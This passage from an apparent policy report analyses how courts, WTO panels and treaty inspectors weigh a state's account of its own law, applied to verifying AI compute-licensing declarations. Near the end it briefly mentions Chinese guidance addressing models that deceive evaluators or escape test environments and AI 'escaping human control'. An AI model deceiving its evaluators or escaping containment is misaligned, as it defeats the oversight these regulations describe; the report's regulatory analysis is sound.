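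The Court thus accepted the respondent state's interpretation of its own law on who could sign the decree. That did not excuse the missing consultation, reasons or detention review, because these were failures to apply the law under any interpretation. Guinea did not have to prove that the reviews had never happened. The Court held that a public authority can usually show that it followed a procedure by producing the paperwork, although this depends on the kind of procedure and how much time has passed. State A should expect a tribunal to ask for licensing files on the same basis.

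Congo's reading also matched official practice at the time of the expulsion, so the case doesn't show how much the Court would trust a reading that a government first put forward in its pleadings. The test's reference to gaining an advantage in a pending case suggests that the Court would be more suspicious of such a reading.

### Two assurances at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO) sends disputes between its members to panels, and the losing side can appeal a panel's legal findings to an Appellate Body. In separate cases in the late 1990s, India and the United States each argued that its officials' instructions or promises fixed a problem in its statute, but only the United States won its case.

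India's case concerned TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property. India had until 2005 to grant patents on medicines and agricultural chemicals, but from 1995 it had to provide "a means" for inventors to file applications and keep their place in the queue. An emergency ordinance had provided one, but it lapsed in March 1995 and Parliament did not replace it. India then relied on unpublished administrative instructions for patent offices to accept and store the applications. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report, India argued that these instructions were a sufficient means.

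But the Patents Act of 1970 did not allow patents on such products and required officials to refuse applications for them. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *India*, the panel reasoned that the Indian constitution permits administrative guidelines only on matters the law does not cover, and the law already covered this one. A competitor might therefore persuade an Indian court to throw out the stored applications. *International obligations and commitments*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reports that the panel ruled against India in September 1997 and that India's appeal failed.

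According to SUNS (1998), a trade newsletter, India's representative, Narayanan, complained that the Appellate Body had ignored India's interpretation of its own law. He argued that the United States had offered only its own reading of the plain text of the Patents Act, and that the judges had treated the panel's doubts as enough. This is a fair point, because if domestic law is a fact, the complaining state should have to prove it. The Appellate Body answered that the United States had made a sufficient case from the text, that India had not rebutted it, and that the panel could not decide whether India had complied with TRIPS without examining Indian law. India's position would have been stronger if it had produced an Indian judgment upholding such instructions, or even their text.

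India won one change on appeal. The panel had required it to eliminate any reasonable doubts about whether the applications would survive, but the Appellate Body required only a sound legal basis. In a statement posted by HSE (2011), a Russian university, India said the panel's requirement would in effect have forced it to legislate for these patents years before 2005. A state that declares its law therefore needs more than an instruction that contradicts the statute, but it doesn't have to remove all doubt about what the law means.

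In the American case, the European Communities challenged Sections 301 to 310 of the US Trade Act of 1974. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Dispute Settlement in the World Trade Organization (WTO)*, they complained that the law required the US Trade Representative to act unilaterally in disputes that belonged at the WTO. One provision set an 18-month deadline for deciding whether another country had violated American trade rights, but WTO proceedings could take longer.

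In an often-cited passage of *United States* (1999), a WTO panel said that it was not bound to accept the American interpretation of American law, but that any member can reasonably expect "considerable deference" to its views on what its own law means. This standard gives a tribunal more discretion than *Diallo* does, since a panel may reject a reading that is weak but not manifestly wrong. The US Supreme Court later took a similar approach to foreign governments' statements in *Animal Science* (2018).

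The WTO panel found that the US statute, read alone, was in breach because it reserved a right to make a decision before WTO proceedings had finished. But WTO members must bring their administrative procedures as well as their laws into line with WTO rules, and the panel treated the many layers of Sections 301 to 310 as a single measure. One layer was the Statement of Administrative Action, which the president had sent to Congress and Congress had approved. In it, the administration undertook to base such decisions on WTO findings, and American lawyers repeated the commitment to the panel orally and in writing. Together these assurances removed the breach, as long as the United States kept them.

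The two outcomes are consistent because the statutes left officials different amounts of discretion. American law did not require the Trade Representative to find a violation, so the administration could promise to use that discretion in a way that complied. Indian law required the patent office to refuse the applications, and officials could not lawfully promise to do otherwise. The American undertaking was also public and had Congress's approval, while India's instructions were unpublished.

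Neither panel could rewrite the law it reviewed. The American Statement, in a passage published by the International Trade Administration, stresses that panels can only recommend that a country meet its obligations. India's Parliament, not the panel, amended the country's Patents Act in 1999.

### When an official certificate is not enough

States also make statements about how their law applies to one person or company, as Italy did in *Soufraki v. United Arab Emirates*, an investment arbitration decided in 2004. Hussein Soufraki, who had a contract to develop a port in Dubai, sued the Emirates under a treaty that protected Italian investors. To prove that he was Italian, he produced passports, certificates of nationality and a letter from the Italian foreign ministry.

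The Emirates replied that Soufraki had lost his Italian nationality in 1991, when he became a Canadian citizen and moved to Canada. Italian law at the time made the loss automatic. A later statute allowed former citizens to recover their nationality by living in Italy for a year. Soufraki said he had done so, but his evidence didn't convince the arbitrators.

The tribunal held that it should give great weight to Italy's nationality law and to how Italian authorities interpreted and applied it, but that it had to decide for itself whether Soufraki was Italian. It treated the certificates as evidence that did not settle the matter. The officials who issued them had apparently not known that he had lost his nationality, so they had never considered whether he had regained it. The tribunal dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, and a review committee upheld the result in 2007, with one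 member dissenting in part.

The arbitrators found that Italian officials had applied Italian law without knowing an essential fact, but did not contradict Italy about what that law meant. The same objection could be made if State A's regulator certified that a company's training run needed no licence and had relied on the company's own estimate of its compute.

An official decision can also be valid at home and have no effect abroad. Liechtenstein naturalised Friedrich Nottebohm in 1939 and later sued Guatemala on his behalf. In 1955 the International Court declined to examine whether the naturalisation was valid under Liechtenstein's law. It held that Liechtenstein could not rely on the naturalisation against Guatemala either way.

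### Clauses that let a state judge for itself

Treaties sometimes give a state's own opinion legal force. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main agreement on trade in goods. It allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests if the action relates to nuclear materials, relates to arms traffic or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, and governments disagreed for decades about whether a tribunal could review its use at all.

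When a treaty exception lacks words like "it considers", a tribunal decides for itself whether the exception applies. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, the International Court of Justice noted that the security exception in their friendship treaty lacked the GATT's wording, and it judged for itself whether the American measures were necessary. In *Diallo*, Congo claimed "compelling reasons of national security" for denying Diallo a hearing. The Court answered that a state cannot be left to decide alone when to set aside an important treaty guarantee. Congo had to show that such reasons existed, or at least that someone could reasonably have concluded that they did. It offered no evidence. The AI convention's national security exception also lacks the words "it considers".

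*Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) was the first WTO ruling on the meaning of the security exception in Article XXI of the GATT. Ukraine had complained that Russia was blocking Ukrainian goods on their way to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and argued that the panel had no jurisdiction to go further, and the United States supported the view that only the state concerned could judge. The panel disagreed and decided for itself whether there was an emergency in international relations, which it defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. It found that relations between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 clearly met this definition.

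The panel let Russia decide what its essential security interests were and what was necessary to protect them, but required good faith in both decisions. A state must describe its interests well enough to show that they are genuine. The further the emergency is from armed conflict, the more detail it must give. Its measures must also be a plausible way to protect those interests. Russia met this low standard and won the case.

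Later panels used the same approach and sometimes ruled against the state. After Saudi Arabia cut relations with Qatar in 2017, Qatar complained that the Saudi authorities were failing to protect beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, from a pirate service that copied its programmes. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's security interests could explain measures that kept beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, since the aim was to end contact with Qataris. But it found no plausible link between those interests and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute the pirates, whose copying also harmed rights holders from other countries.

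In December 2022, panels rejected the United States' security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium and of its rule that goods from Hong Kong be labelled "China". In each case they found no emergency grave enough to qualify for the security exception. The United States replied that its security was not a matter for WTO panels and appealed. The Appellate Body had stopped functioning in 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, so the appeals left the rulings without legal force. Saudi Arabia had also appealed the ruling against it, in a dispute that it and Qatar later ended. Of these rulings, WTO members formally adopted only the one in which Russia had successfully invoked the exception. The panels' reasoning is consistent, but no losing state has yet accepted it.

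A self-judging clause also doesn't release a state from other duties. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), France had refused to share a judicial file with Djibouti. The treaty between them allowed refusal if a state "considers" that its security would suffer. The International Court of Justice found that France's reasons fell within this exception. It still held France in breach because the treaty required reasons for any refusal, and France had not given Djibouti any.

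### Does State A's licensing law cover fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. In the earlier example, a company in State A needs a licence only if the computation it used for fine-tuning counts towards the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If State A declares that its statute covers fine-tuning and another party disputes this, the likely result depends on what supports the declaration.

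| What the evidence shows | Likely treatment of State A's reading | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| The statute says "training run" without defining it, and the regulator has counted fine-tuning since before the dispute | The tribunal accepts it | *Diallo* |
| State A's highest court has ruled that fine-tuning does not count | The tribunal follows the court and rejects the government's view | *Serbian* and *Brazilian Loans* |
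| State A's courts disagree with one another | The tribunal chooses the better reading | *Brazilian Loans* |
| The statute expressly excludes fine-tuning, and only an internal memo includes it | The tribunal rejects it | *India – Patents* |
| The statute lets the regulator exempt fine-tuning, and the government formally undertakes that it will not | The tribunal accepts it for as long as the undertaking stands | *US – Section 301* |
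| The regulator certifies that this company's fine-tuning stayed below the threshold | The tribunal weighs the certificate and asks what the regulator knew | *Soufraki* |

The timing of the declaration would affect its credibility. A government that announces a broad reading before any dispute, and makes its own companies apply for licences under it, accepts a burden on its own industry. If it announces that reading only after another party has accused it of leaving a gap, it looks more like the litigant that *Diallo* warns about. A narrow reading could be just as convenient, since State A might argue that fine-tuning had never counted in order to excuse the company's unlicensed run.

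State A's statute does not determine whether the treaty itself covers fine-tuning. The tribunal would interpret the treaty's words in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, as it would for any other party. If it concluded that the treaty covers fine-tuning and State A's law does not, State A would be in breach. Under Article 27, State A could not use the wording of its statute as a defence, even if its regulator had applied the statute in good faith.

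### Is the data centre military?

Suppose State A left a sixth data centre out of its declaration because, it says, the site is military. Its defence ministry owns the building, and a decree lists it as a military installation. The decree proves how State A classifies the site, but *Diallo* shows that a treaty's protection does not depend on the label that domestic law attaches. In that case, the International Court of Justice said that it mattered little whether Congolese law called Mr Diallo's removal an "expulsion" or a "refoulement" (a turning back).

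If the compute treaty has no military exception, the classification is irrelevant and State A should have declared the chips. If the treaty exempts sites "used exclusively for military purposes", the tribunal would have to decide how State A uses the building, and State A would have to support its claim with evidence. The International Court took a similar approach in a whaling case. Japan had issued permits to kill whales for scientific research, under a treaty that let each government grant such permits on the conditions it thought fit. In 2014 the Court held that Japan's perception alone could not determine whether the killing was for research. It examined the programme's design, found that it did not fit its stated scientific aims, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

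A clause that exempted whatever State A "considers necessary for its essential security" would give it far more discretion. Under the reasoning in *Traffic in Transit*, State A could decide that secrecy about military computing was an essential interest and that withholding the site's chip count was necessary. It would still have to explain the interest in good faith, and the tribunal would still decide whether any factual conditions in the clause were met. If the company that runs the building rented half the chips to commercial developers, State A would struggle to give a plausible security reason for leaving those chips out, much as Saudi Arabia struggled to justify its conduct over the pirate broadcaster.

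Secrecy would make even this limited review difficult. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain refused to hand over naval orders on security grounds, and the International Court declined to draw conclusions against it from the refusal alone. But the Court also said that when one state has exclusive control of the territory where events took place, its opponent may rely more freely on indirect evidence. A party that cannot enter State A's sixth site might therefore build a case from its power supply, customers and purchase records.

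The parties could also rule out review altogether. The trade agreement between the United States and Peru provides that if a party invokes the security exception, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies". In a compute treaty, such a clause would let State A exempt any building by calling it military.

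## How national courts treat a foreign government's account of its law

State A's account of its licensing law could also come before a foreign court in a lawsuit between companies. Suppose American customers sue State A's data centre operators in New York for agreeing to ration computing power and raise its price. The operators answer that State A's AI law required the agreement, and State A's regulator writes to the judge to confirm it. The judge must then decide how far to believe the regulator.

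American judges fairly often receive a foreign government's account of its own law, because a foreign government can file a brief as an amicus curiae, an outsider who offers the court its views on a case. According to Fahrenthold's *Respectful Consideration*, 46 countries filed 68 such briefs with the US Supreme Court between 1978 and 2013, and 30 of the briefs discussed the country's own law.

### Comity, immunity, act of state and deference

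Comity is the respect that one country's courts give to another country's laws, acts and interests, although international law does not require it. American judges apply it in two main ways. They may read an American statute as not covering conduct abroad, on the assumption that Congress did not mean to interfere unreasonably with other governments. They may also decline to hear a case that belongs in a foreign court. Lawyers sometimes use "comity" to refer to a whole group of doctrines, although these deal with different legal questions.

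Argentina took control of 51% of the Argentine oil company YPF in 2012 without making the offer to buy out the other shareholders that the company's bylaws required. Two groups of investors sued in New York and won $16.1 billion, about 45% of Argentina's national budget for 2024. In *Petersen Energía Inversora et al. v. Argentine Republic* (2026), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, overturned the award.

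| Doctrine | What the judge asks | Effect if it applies | What happened in the YPF case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Can anyone sue this state here? | The claim against the state ends | Argentina lost on this point in 2018, because its duty to the shareholders was commercial |
| Act of state | Would I have to declare a foreign government's official act on its own territory invalid? | The judge treats the act as valid | The trial judge rejected the argument, and the appeals court did not rule on it |
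| Comity | Should American law, or this court, give way? | The judge reads the statute narrowly or steps aside | The appeals court left the question open |
| Deference on meaning | What does the foreign law say, and how much weight should its government's reading get? | The government's reading gets some weight and the case continues | The appeals court considered Argentina's reading and ruled in its favour |

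A judge can fully accept a foreign government's reading of its law and still rule against the party that relies on it. If State A's regulator convinced the judge in New York that the AI law required rationing, the judge would still have to decide whether to apply American antitrust law. Chinese vitamin manufacturers faced both questions in a lawsuit that lasted more than sixteen years.

### The vitamin C cartel

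Chinese companies had about 60% of the world market for vitamin C by 2001, according to the Second Circuit's *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (2021). American buyers sued four of the manufacturers in 2005 for fixing export prices and volumes, which US antitrust law prohibits. The manufacturers largely accepted that they had done this, but argued in their defence that Chinese law had required it.

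In 2006 China's Ministry of Commerce filed a brief supporting the manufacturers. It was the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The ministry said that it supervised the chamber of commerce through which the manufacturers coordinated, and that the alleged cartel was a pricing system "mandated by the government of China". Under rules dating from 2002, exporters took each contract to the chamber, which checked the price against the industry's agreed price and stamped the contract with a seal called a chop. Customs officers let vitamin C leave the country only if the contract had a chop. The minimum price was $3.35 a kilogram.

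The buyers replied that the ministry had identified no written rule expressly ordering the manufacturers to agree on prices. The chamber had announced that the manufacturers were limiting exports voluntarily, "without any government intervention". From 2002, the charter of its vitamin C subcommittee let members resign. China had also told the World Trade Organization in 2002 that it "gave up export administration" of vitamin C.

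The trial court gave the ministry's brief "substantial deference" in 2008 but let the case continue, because some evidence suggested that the price-fixing was voluntary. It ruled in 2011 that Chinese law had not required the conduct. Three of the manufacturers settled before the jury's 2013 verdict. The jury found against the fourth and its parent company, and the court tripled the damages, as American antitrust law requires, awarding the buyers about $147 million.

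The Second Circuit threw out this judgment in 2016. It held that when a foreign government takes part in a case and explains its own law, American courts are "bound to defer" to any reasonable explanation. The judges therefore looked only at the ministry's brief and the sources it cited. They added that the trial court's thorough review of the evidence would have been "entirely appropriate" if China had not appeared. Under this rule, a government could change the result of a case by filing a plausible brief, even if better evidence contradicted it.

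In *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* (2018), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule that a federal court must treat a foreign government's statement of its own law as conclusive. The court owes the statement "respectful consideration" but may look at any other relevant material.

The Court relied mainly on Rule 44.1 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Until 1966, American courts treated foreign law as a fact that the parties had to prove, as international tribunals still do. Rule 44.1 made it a question of law, so judges may do their own research and appeals courts decide the question afresh. The Supreme Court said the Second Circuit was wrong to describe the ministry's brief as a kind of sworn evidence, because the brief addressed a legal question.

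The Court also drew a comparison with the American states. Federal judges must follow a state's highest court on the meaning of that state's law, but they owe only respectful consideration to the views of the state's attorney general. The Permanent Court of International Justice had similarly relied on French judges in the *Serbian Loans* case. The Second Circuit had argued that the United States would want foreign courts to defer to its statements. The Supreme Court answered that the US government had not historically asked for such deference, and had told a WTO panel in 2002 that the government's reading of American law did not bind the panel.

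The Supreme Court took no view on what Chinese law had required, and sent the case back.

### Why the manufacturers won anyway

In 2021 the Second Circuit dismissed the case again, by two votes to one. The majority concluded that Chinese law had required the manufacturers to fix prices. It started with the Chinese regulations and the chamber's charters, then turned to minutes and industry reports from the time, and used the ministry's submissions, which it did not treat as binding, to confirm what it had found. The submissions helped most with vague expressions such as "industry self-discipline", which the ministry explained as a duty to coordinate.

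This conclusion didn't end the case, because American law can apply to conduct that foreign law requires. The next question was whether there was a "true conflict", meaning that nobody could obey both countries' laws. In *Hartford Fire* (1993), London reinsurers had failed on this point. Britain argued in their support that their conduct was consistent with British law and policy, but British law did not require it, so they could have complied with American law too. On the majority's reading, the vitamin C manufacturers could not have obeyed both countries' laws.

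In its comity analysis, the majority considered only what Chinese law required on its face and held that enforcement was largely irrelevant. A separate defence, foreign sovereign compulsion, requires a company to show that its government ordered the conduct and would probably have punished disobedience severely. The manufacturers would have struggled with that defence, since enforcement was patchy and the jury had found that China did not "actually" compel them.

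The majority then weighed the other interests. The defendants were Chinese manufacturers acting in China, and China had protested repeatedly. The United States would also expect a Chinese court to accept the same defence from an American exporter. Against this, the manufacturers could foresee that American buyers would pay more. The court had already worked out for itself that Chinese law supported the manufacturers' defence, and the majority decided on grounds of comity that US antitrust law did not reach their conduct.

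The dissenting judge argued that Chinese law required at most a minimum price. The manufacturers had agreed on higher prices, and an executive of one of them testified that nobody outside the company cared what it charged above the minimum. The majority replied that the rules also called for "industry-wide negotiated prices", so the duty to coordinate went beyond the minimum, but it conceded that the chop system seemed to enforce only the minimum. The dissent is especially persuasive on damages. The buyers' expert had assumed that China would have enforced the $3.35 minimum, so the award covered only the amount above it, which in the dissenting judge's view the manufacturers had chosen to add.

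The US government had also criticised the 2016 ruling for giving too much weight to China's objections and too little to the American victims. The comity analysis in 2021 was very similar, but the Supreme Court declined to review the second dismissal, as Certpool's record of the court's docket shows (*Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd*).

### The five factors

The Supreme Court said that no single formula would fit every case, but it listed five relevant considerations. On remand, the majority and the dissenter applied these considerations to the same submissions and disagreed about how much weight the submissions deserved.

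A judge asks whether the statement is clear and thorough and cites the texts behind it. The majority thought the ministry had given a coherent account based on the regulations, although its main brief sometimes described repealed rules in the present tense. The dissenter considered this confusion more serious, and also noted that the ministry had not addressed the members' right to resign or a clause that let officials suspend the price checks.

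**Context and purpose.** The ministry made all of its submissions during the litigation and had signed an agreement with the manufacturers recording their common interest. The majority took the ministry's account of compulsion "with more than a grain of salt" but gave some weight to China's unprecedented decision to appear. The dissenter thought the appearance did not make up for China having first taken this position when its companies needed it.

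**Transparency of the legal system.** The majority thought this factor pointed both ways and gave it little weight. When a legal system is opaque, foreign judges need more help from officials but are less able to check what those officials tell them. For a treaty that depends on verification, the difficulty of checking should probably matter more than the need for help.

**Role and authority of the speaker.** The ministry was China's highest administrative authority on foreign trade, and officials in Beijing had helped edit its brief. The majority gave this considerable weight. A statement from a junior official, or from a ministry with a different remit, would presumably receive less.

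**Consistency with past positions.** The buyers' best evidence on this factor was China's statement to the WTO. The majority thought the two accounts might be compatible, because China could have given up direct control in 2002 by handing it to the chamber. Even if they conflicted, the majority found it "entirely plausible" that China had exaggerated its compliance to the WTO. State A's declaration resembles China's statement to the WTO more closely than it resembles the brief, so a court could also suspect State A of telling the treaty body what it wants to hear.

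Holding a government to its first account of its law can also produce the wrong answer. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), an appeals court in Atlanta upheld convictions for importing Caribbean lobster tails in breach of Honduran law. Honduran officials had told the trial court that the laws were valid, but Honduras changed its position and supported the defendants on appeal. Fahrenthold recounts that Honduran courts had by then annulled one of the laws, another was no longer in force, and an official reinterpretation of the third excluded the defendants' conduct. The American court kept to the original account, and the defendants faced sentences of up to eight years. An inspectorate should treat an unexplained change of position as suspicious, but states also need to be able to correct a mistaken declaration.

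Suppose we are scoring a declaration by State A. Before any dispute arose, its foreign ministry wrote one sentence stating that the law requires a licence for any training run above 10^25 FLOP. State A publishes its statutes but keeps its licensing decisions secret.

| Factor | Score | Reason | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity, thoroughness and support | Weak | The sentence gives the threshold but cites no provision and does not mention fine-tuning | The text of the statute, the regulator's guidance and an answer on fine-tuning |
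| Context and purpose | Fair | There was no dispute to win, but State A wants to look compliant | Proof that State A already applies this reading to its own companies |
| Transparency of the legal system | Fair | Outsiders can read the statute but not see how the regulator uses it | Published licensing decisions, without trade secrets |
| Role and authority of the speaker | Fair | The foreign ministry represents the state abroad but does not administer the statute | The regulator's signature, or a ruling from State A's highest court |
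| Consistency with past positions | Untested | State A has made no earlier statement on the subject | The same account in advice to companies and in reports to other bodies |

Based on this declaration, a judge would probably accept that the licensing law exists. The declaration would be of little use on a disputed point such as fine-tuning, because State A did not address it.

The five factors apply only to what a law means. They would not help State A prove that it has 200,000 H100-equivalents or that its regulator enforces the licence rule. The US Supreme Court noted that the Chinese ministry's brief was a source on a legal question and "not an attestation to facts". The final ruling for the manufacturers is also poor evidence that China enforced its pricing rules, since the majority based it on the rules as written.

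### Two recent rulings

Courts have applied the standard in at least two very large cases since 2024, one about Venezuelan bonds and the other the YPF dispute.

Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, asked a federal court in New York to declare some of its bonds invalid. A 50.1% stake in CITGO Holding, the parent of an American refiner, secured the bonds. The Venezuelan constitution requires the National Assembly to approve some "national public interest contracts". PDVSA had not obtained approval for the bonds, and argued that they were contracts of this kind. A brief for the Venezuelan Republic supported this argument, but it came from the opposition government that Washington recognised, not from Nicolás Maduro's government in Caracas.

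In *Petroleos De Venezuela S.A. et al v. MUFG Union Bank N.A* (2025), Judge Katherine Polk Failla held that the bonds were valid. She relied on a Venezuelan Supreme Court decision that the rule covers only contracts to which the Republic itself is a party. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The Billion-Dollar Determination of Foreign Law Question* reports that two of PDVSA's experts had acknowledged in earlier academic work that this decision was binding. Failla said she had considered the Republic's view carefully, taking account of the brief's context and purpose, but could not reconcile it with Venezuelan law.

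In 2016, the Second Circuit said it knew of no case in which an American court had rejected a foreign government's reading of its own law after that government appeared before it. In its opinion two years later, the Supreme Court mentioned a 2001 case in which judges refused to adopt Iran's reading of Iranian law because Iran's own experts did not support it. The Venezuelan ruling is a clearer example of a court rejecting a government's reading.

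Argentina did better in the YPF case. The Second Circuit quoted the "respectful consideration" standard and then examined Argentina's civil code, expropriation law and court decisions. It found that YPF's bylaws did not give one shareholder a right to damages from another and that, even if they did, the expropriation law barred third-party claims that would "impede" an expropriation. It based the second finding partly on a 1975 ruling in which Argentina's Supreme Court refused to enforce a contract that required five years' notice before an expropriation. One judge dissented.

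The opinion mentions the standard only briefly and cites Argentina's expert witnesses as well as its cases, so it is hard to tell how much the government's own reading contributed to the result. This supports a common criticism of the 2018 decision. Fahrenthold calls the standard ill-defined, and Eichensehr (2019) writes in *Animal Science Products, Inc. v. Hebei Welcome Pharmaceutical Co. Ltd* that it leaves significant questions about deference unresolved.

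### When an official statement was conclusive

The Second Circuit had based its 2016 rule partly on *United States v. Pink* (1942), in which the Supreme Court treated a foreign government's statement as conclusive. Russia had nationalised its insurance companies in 1918, and in 1933 the Soviet government transferred to the United States its claims on their American assets. The United States then sued for the assets of one company's New York branch. The outcome depended on whether the nationalisation decree covered property outside Russia. The Soviet justice commissariat certified that it did, and the Supreme Court accepted this as final because the commissariat had the power to interpret Russian law.

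Some lower courts took *Pink* to mean that every official statement of this kind is binding. In a 1976 case about oil royalties, for example, a federal court in Delaware held that it had to accept an opinion from Mexico's attorney general.

The Supreme Court confined *Pink* to its unusual circumstances in 2018. *Pink* predated Rule 44.1, the US government had obtained the Soviet statement through diplomatic channels, expert evidence agreed with it, and nothing suggested that the Soviet Union had ever said otherwise. The diplomatic channel is the weakest of these distinctions, because the US government was suing to collect the assets and needed a statement that supported its claim. Agreement with independent evidence is a better reason to trust a statement, but it also means the court could have reached the same result without treating the statement as conclusive.

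### A European procedure for asking

Under the Council of Europe's *European Convention on Information on Foreign Law* (1968), a court hearing a civil or commercial case can send specific questions about another member state's law to a designated agency in that state. The reply must be objective and impartial, and should include the relevant statutes and court decisions where appropriate. Under Article 8, the reply "shall not bind" the court that asked. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the European Convention on Information on Foreign Law* (1968) attributes this to the drafters' wish to respect the courts' independence.

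A state may refuse to reply if the case affects its interests, including economic or political ones, or if answering might harm its sovereignty or security. The drafters allowed this partly to prevent doubts about the replies' impartiality. Courts can therefore disagree even with a state that has no stake in the case. State A always has a stake when it declares that it complies with a treaty, so there is less reason to treat its declaration as conclusive than there is for a reply under the convention.

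Treaty inspectors could not use the procedure as it stands, because only judicial authorities may ask questions, and only after a case has begun, but the convention lets member states agree to extend it to other authorities and other areas of law. A compute treaty could copy the useful parts, such as a named office in each state, precise written questions, and replies with the legal texts attached. It would also have to narrow the right to refuse, because otherwise State A could decline to answer every important question.

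### Why comity does not govern inspectors

Comity helps a national court decide when to refrain from applying its own country's law or exercising its jurisdiction. The vitamin C judges worried about imposing American rules on Chinese companies in China, which had never agreed to them. Inspectors under a compute treaty would apply rules State A had accepted, using powers it had granted. They would have to stay within those powers, but that duty would come from the treaty rather than from comity.

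The vitamin C manufacturers won because Chinese law required what American law prohibited. State A could not use such a conflict as a defence if its law required or allowed what the treaty prohibited, because Article 27 of the Vienna Convention bars a party from invoking its own law to justify failing to perform a treaty.

Judges may properly weigh diplomatic considerations, but doing so could damage an inspectorate. The Second Circuit treated China's protests as a reason for dismissal, partly because American courts try to leave foreign policy to the president and Congress. If inspectors weighed protests the same way, they would go easiest on the governments that complained most. The other parties need an accurate finding before they can decide whether it is worth a diplomatic quarrel.

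The five factors would still make a sensible checklist for inspectors who have to read a foreign statute, and the parties could write them into the treaty or the inspectorate's manual. They could also choose a more deferential rule, such as *Diallo*'s test of whether a state's reading is "manifestly incorrect". Either standard would bind the inspectors because the parties had agreed to it.

National courts could become involved if governments enforced the treaty through domestic law. Suppose the United States banned chip exports to any country without a licensing law that met the treaty's standard, then fined a company for selling to State A. If the company challenged the fine, an American judge might have to determine what State A's law required, and would owe respectful consideration to State A's statement about that law. The judgment would settle whether the company had to pay, but the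 inspectorate could still reach a different conclusion about State A's law.

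## Checking that a declared AI rule exists and is enforced

To reach its own conclusion about State A's law, an inspectorate has to break the declaration "we have a licensing rule" into smaller claims and find evidence for each.

| Claim | What an inspector looks for | How the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The text exists | Publication in the official gazette | The rule is a draft, or nobody outside the government has seen it |
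| It is in force | Start date, amendments, suspensions | The legislature has postponed it |
| It is binding | Mandatory wording, an issuer with legal power, penalties | It is guidance |
| It covers the relevant actors | Scope and exemptions | It leaves out laboratories that keep their models to themselves |
| An authority can enforce it | Powers to inspect and punish, staff, budget | The regulator can only make recommendations |
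| The authority has enforced it | Licensing decisions, inspections, fines | Companies ignore the rule and nothing happens |

Inspectors can find it hard to establish even that a declared rule exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of civilian rules, leaves out defence and national security because governments often regulate those areas through unpublished instruments. An outsider can't tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. If State A says that a secret decree covers its military data centres, inspectors should record the rule as unproven until State A shows them the decree.

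The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has a test for telling binding rules from guidance. A document counts as binding if it uses mandatory language, a competent authority issued or approved it, and breaking it carries sanctions. Even a document titled "guideline" can pass. FATF assessors credit only measures that are in force by the end of their visit, so bills don't count.

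Evidence of enforcement is the easiest kind for a government to present selectively. State A's regulator could hand over fourteen tidy files and say nothing about the companies that never applied for a licence. An inspector would learn more by starting from the models. She could list the ten largest models that companies in State A have released, ask for the licence for each, and ask what the regulator did about any model that lacked one. This method would still miss unreleased models.

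### China's regulation and its safety framework

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* illustrate these tests. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. Those dates are easy to confirm, but the English copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists a proposal date exactly a year after the enactment date, which is a good reason to consult the official text.

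The Measures are binding. Providers must use lawfully sourced data and models, and explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities. Article 21 mostly relies on penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those statutes have no suitable penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

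A declaration is more likely to be wrong about what a rule covers. Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a very large model for internal use without being subject to the Measures. Once a company launches a public service, regulators can review how it trained the model, as Poe Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside the laboratory. If China declared that its law regulates the training of frontier models, the statement would be true only of models offered to the public.

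The CAC has used its powers. It announced that 302 generative AI services had completed the filing process by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. It also reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, which dealt with problems such as unlabelled or harmful content and unregistered services. These are the regulator's own figures. They are good evidence that China polices AI services, but very weak evidence about training runs.

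The *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is only guidance, but it covers more of what a compute treaty would address, including models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it with companies and research institutes, under the CAC's guidance, to build consensus on good practice. The official announcement of the previous version called it a "technical document", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*.

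Foreign readers could easily miss this. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed the framework to "the Chinese government". ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported that, the day after the framework's release, a foreign ministry spokesman answered questions about AI risk by saying that China was improving its laws and regulations and by citing the new framework.

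China's rules on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are harder to classify. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes a May 2026 policy from three agencies that requires developers to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. Whether the policy is binding depends on its exact wording and on what happens to developers who ignore it. China has also started drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, and a foreign ministry official told a UN meeting in August that work on broader AI legislation was speeding up (The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). A declaration should not list the draft standard or the planned legislation as existing law.

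### Who can speak for China

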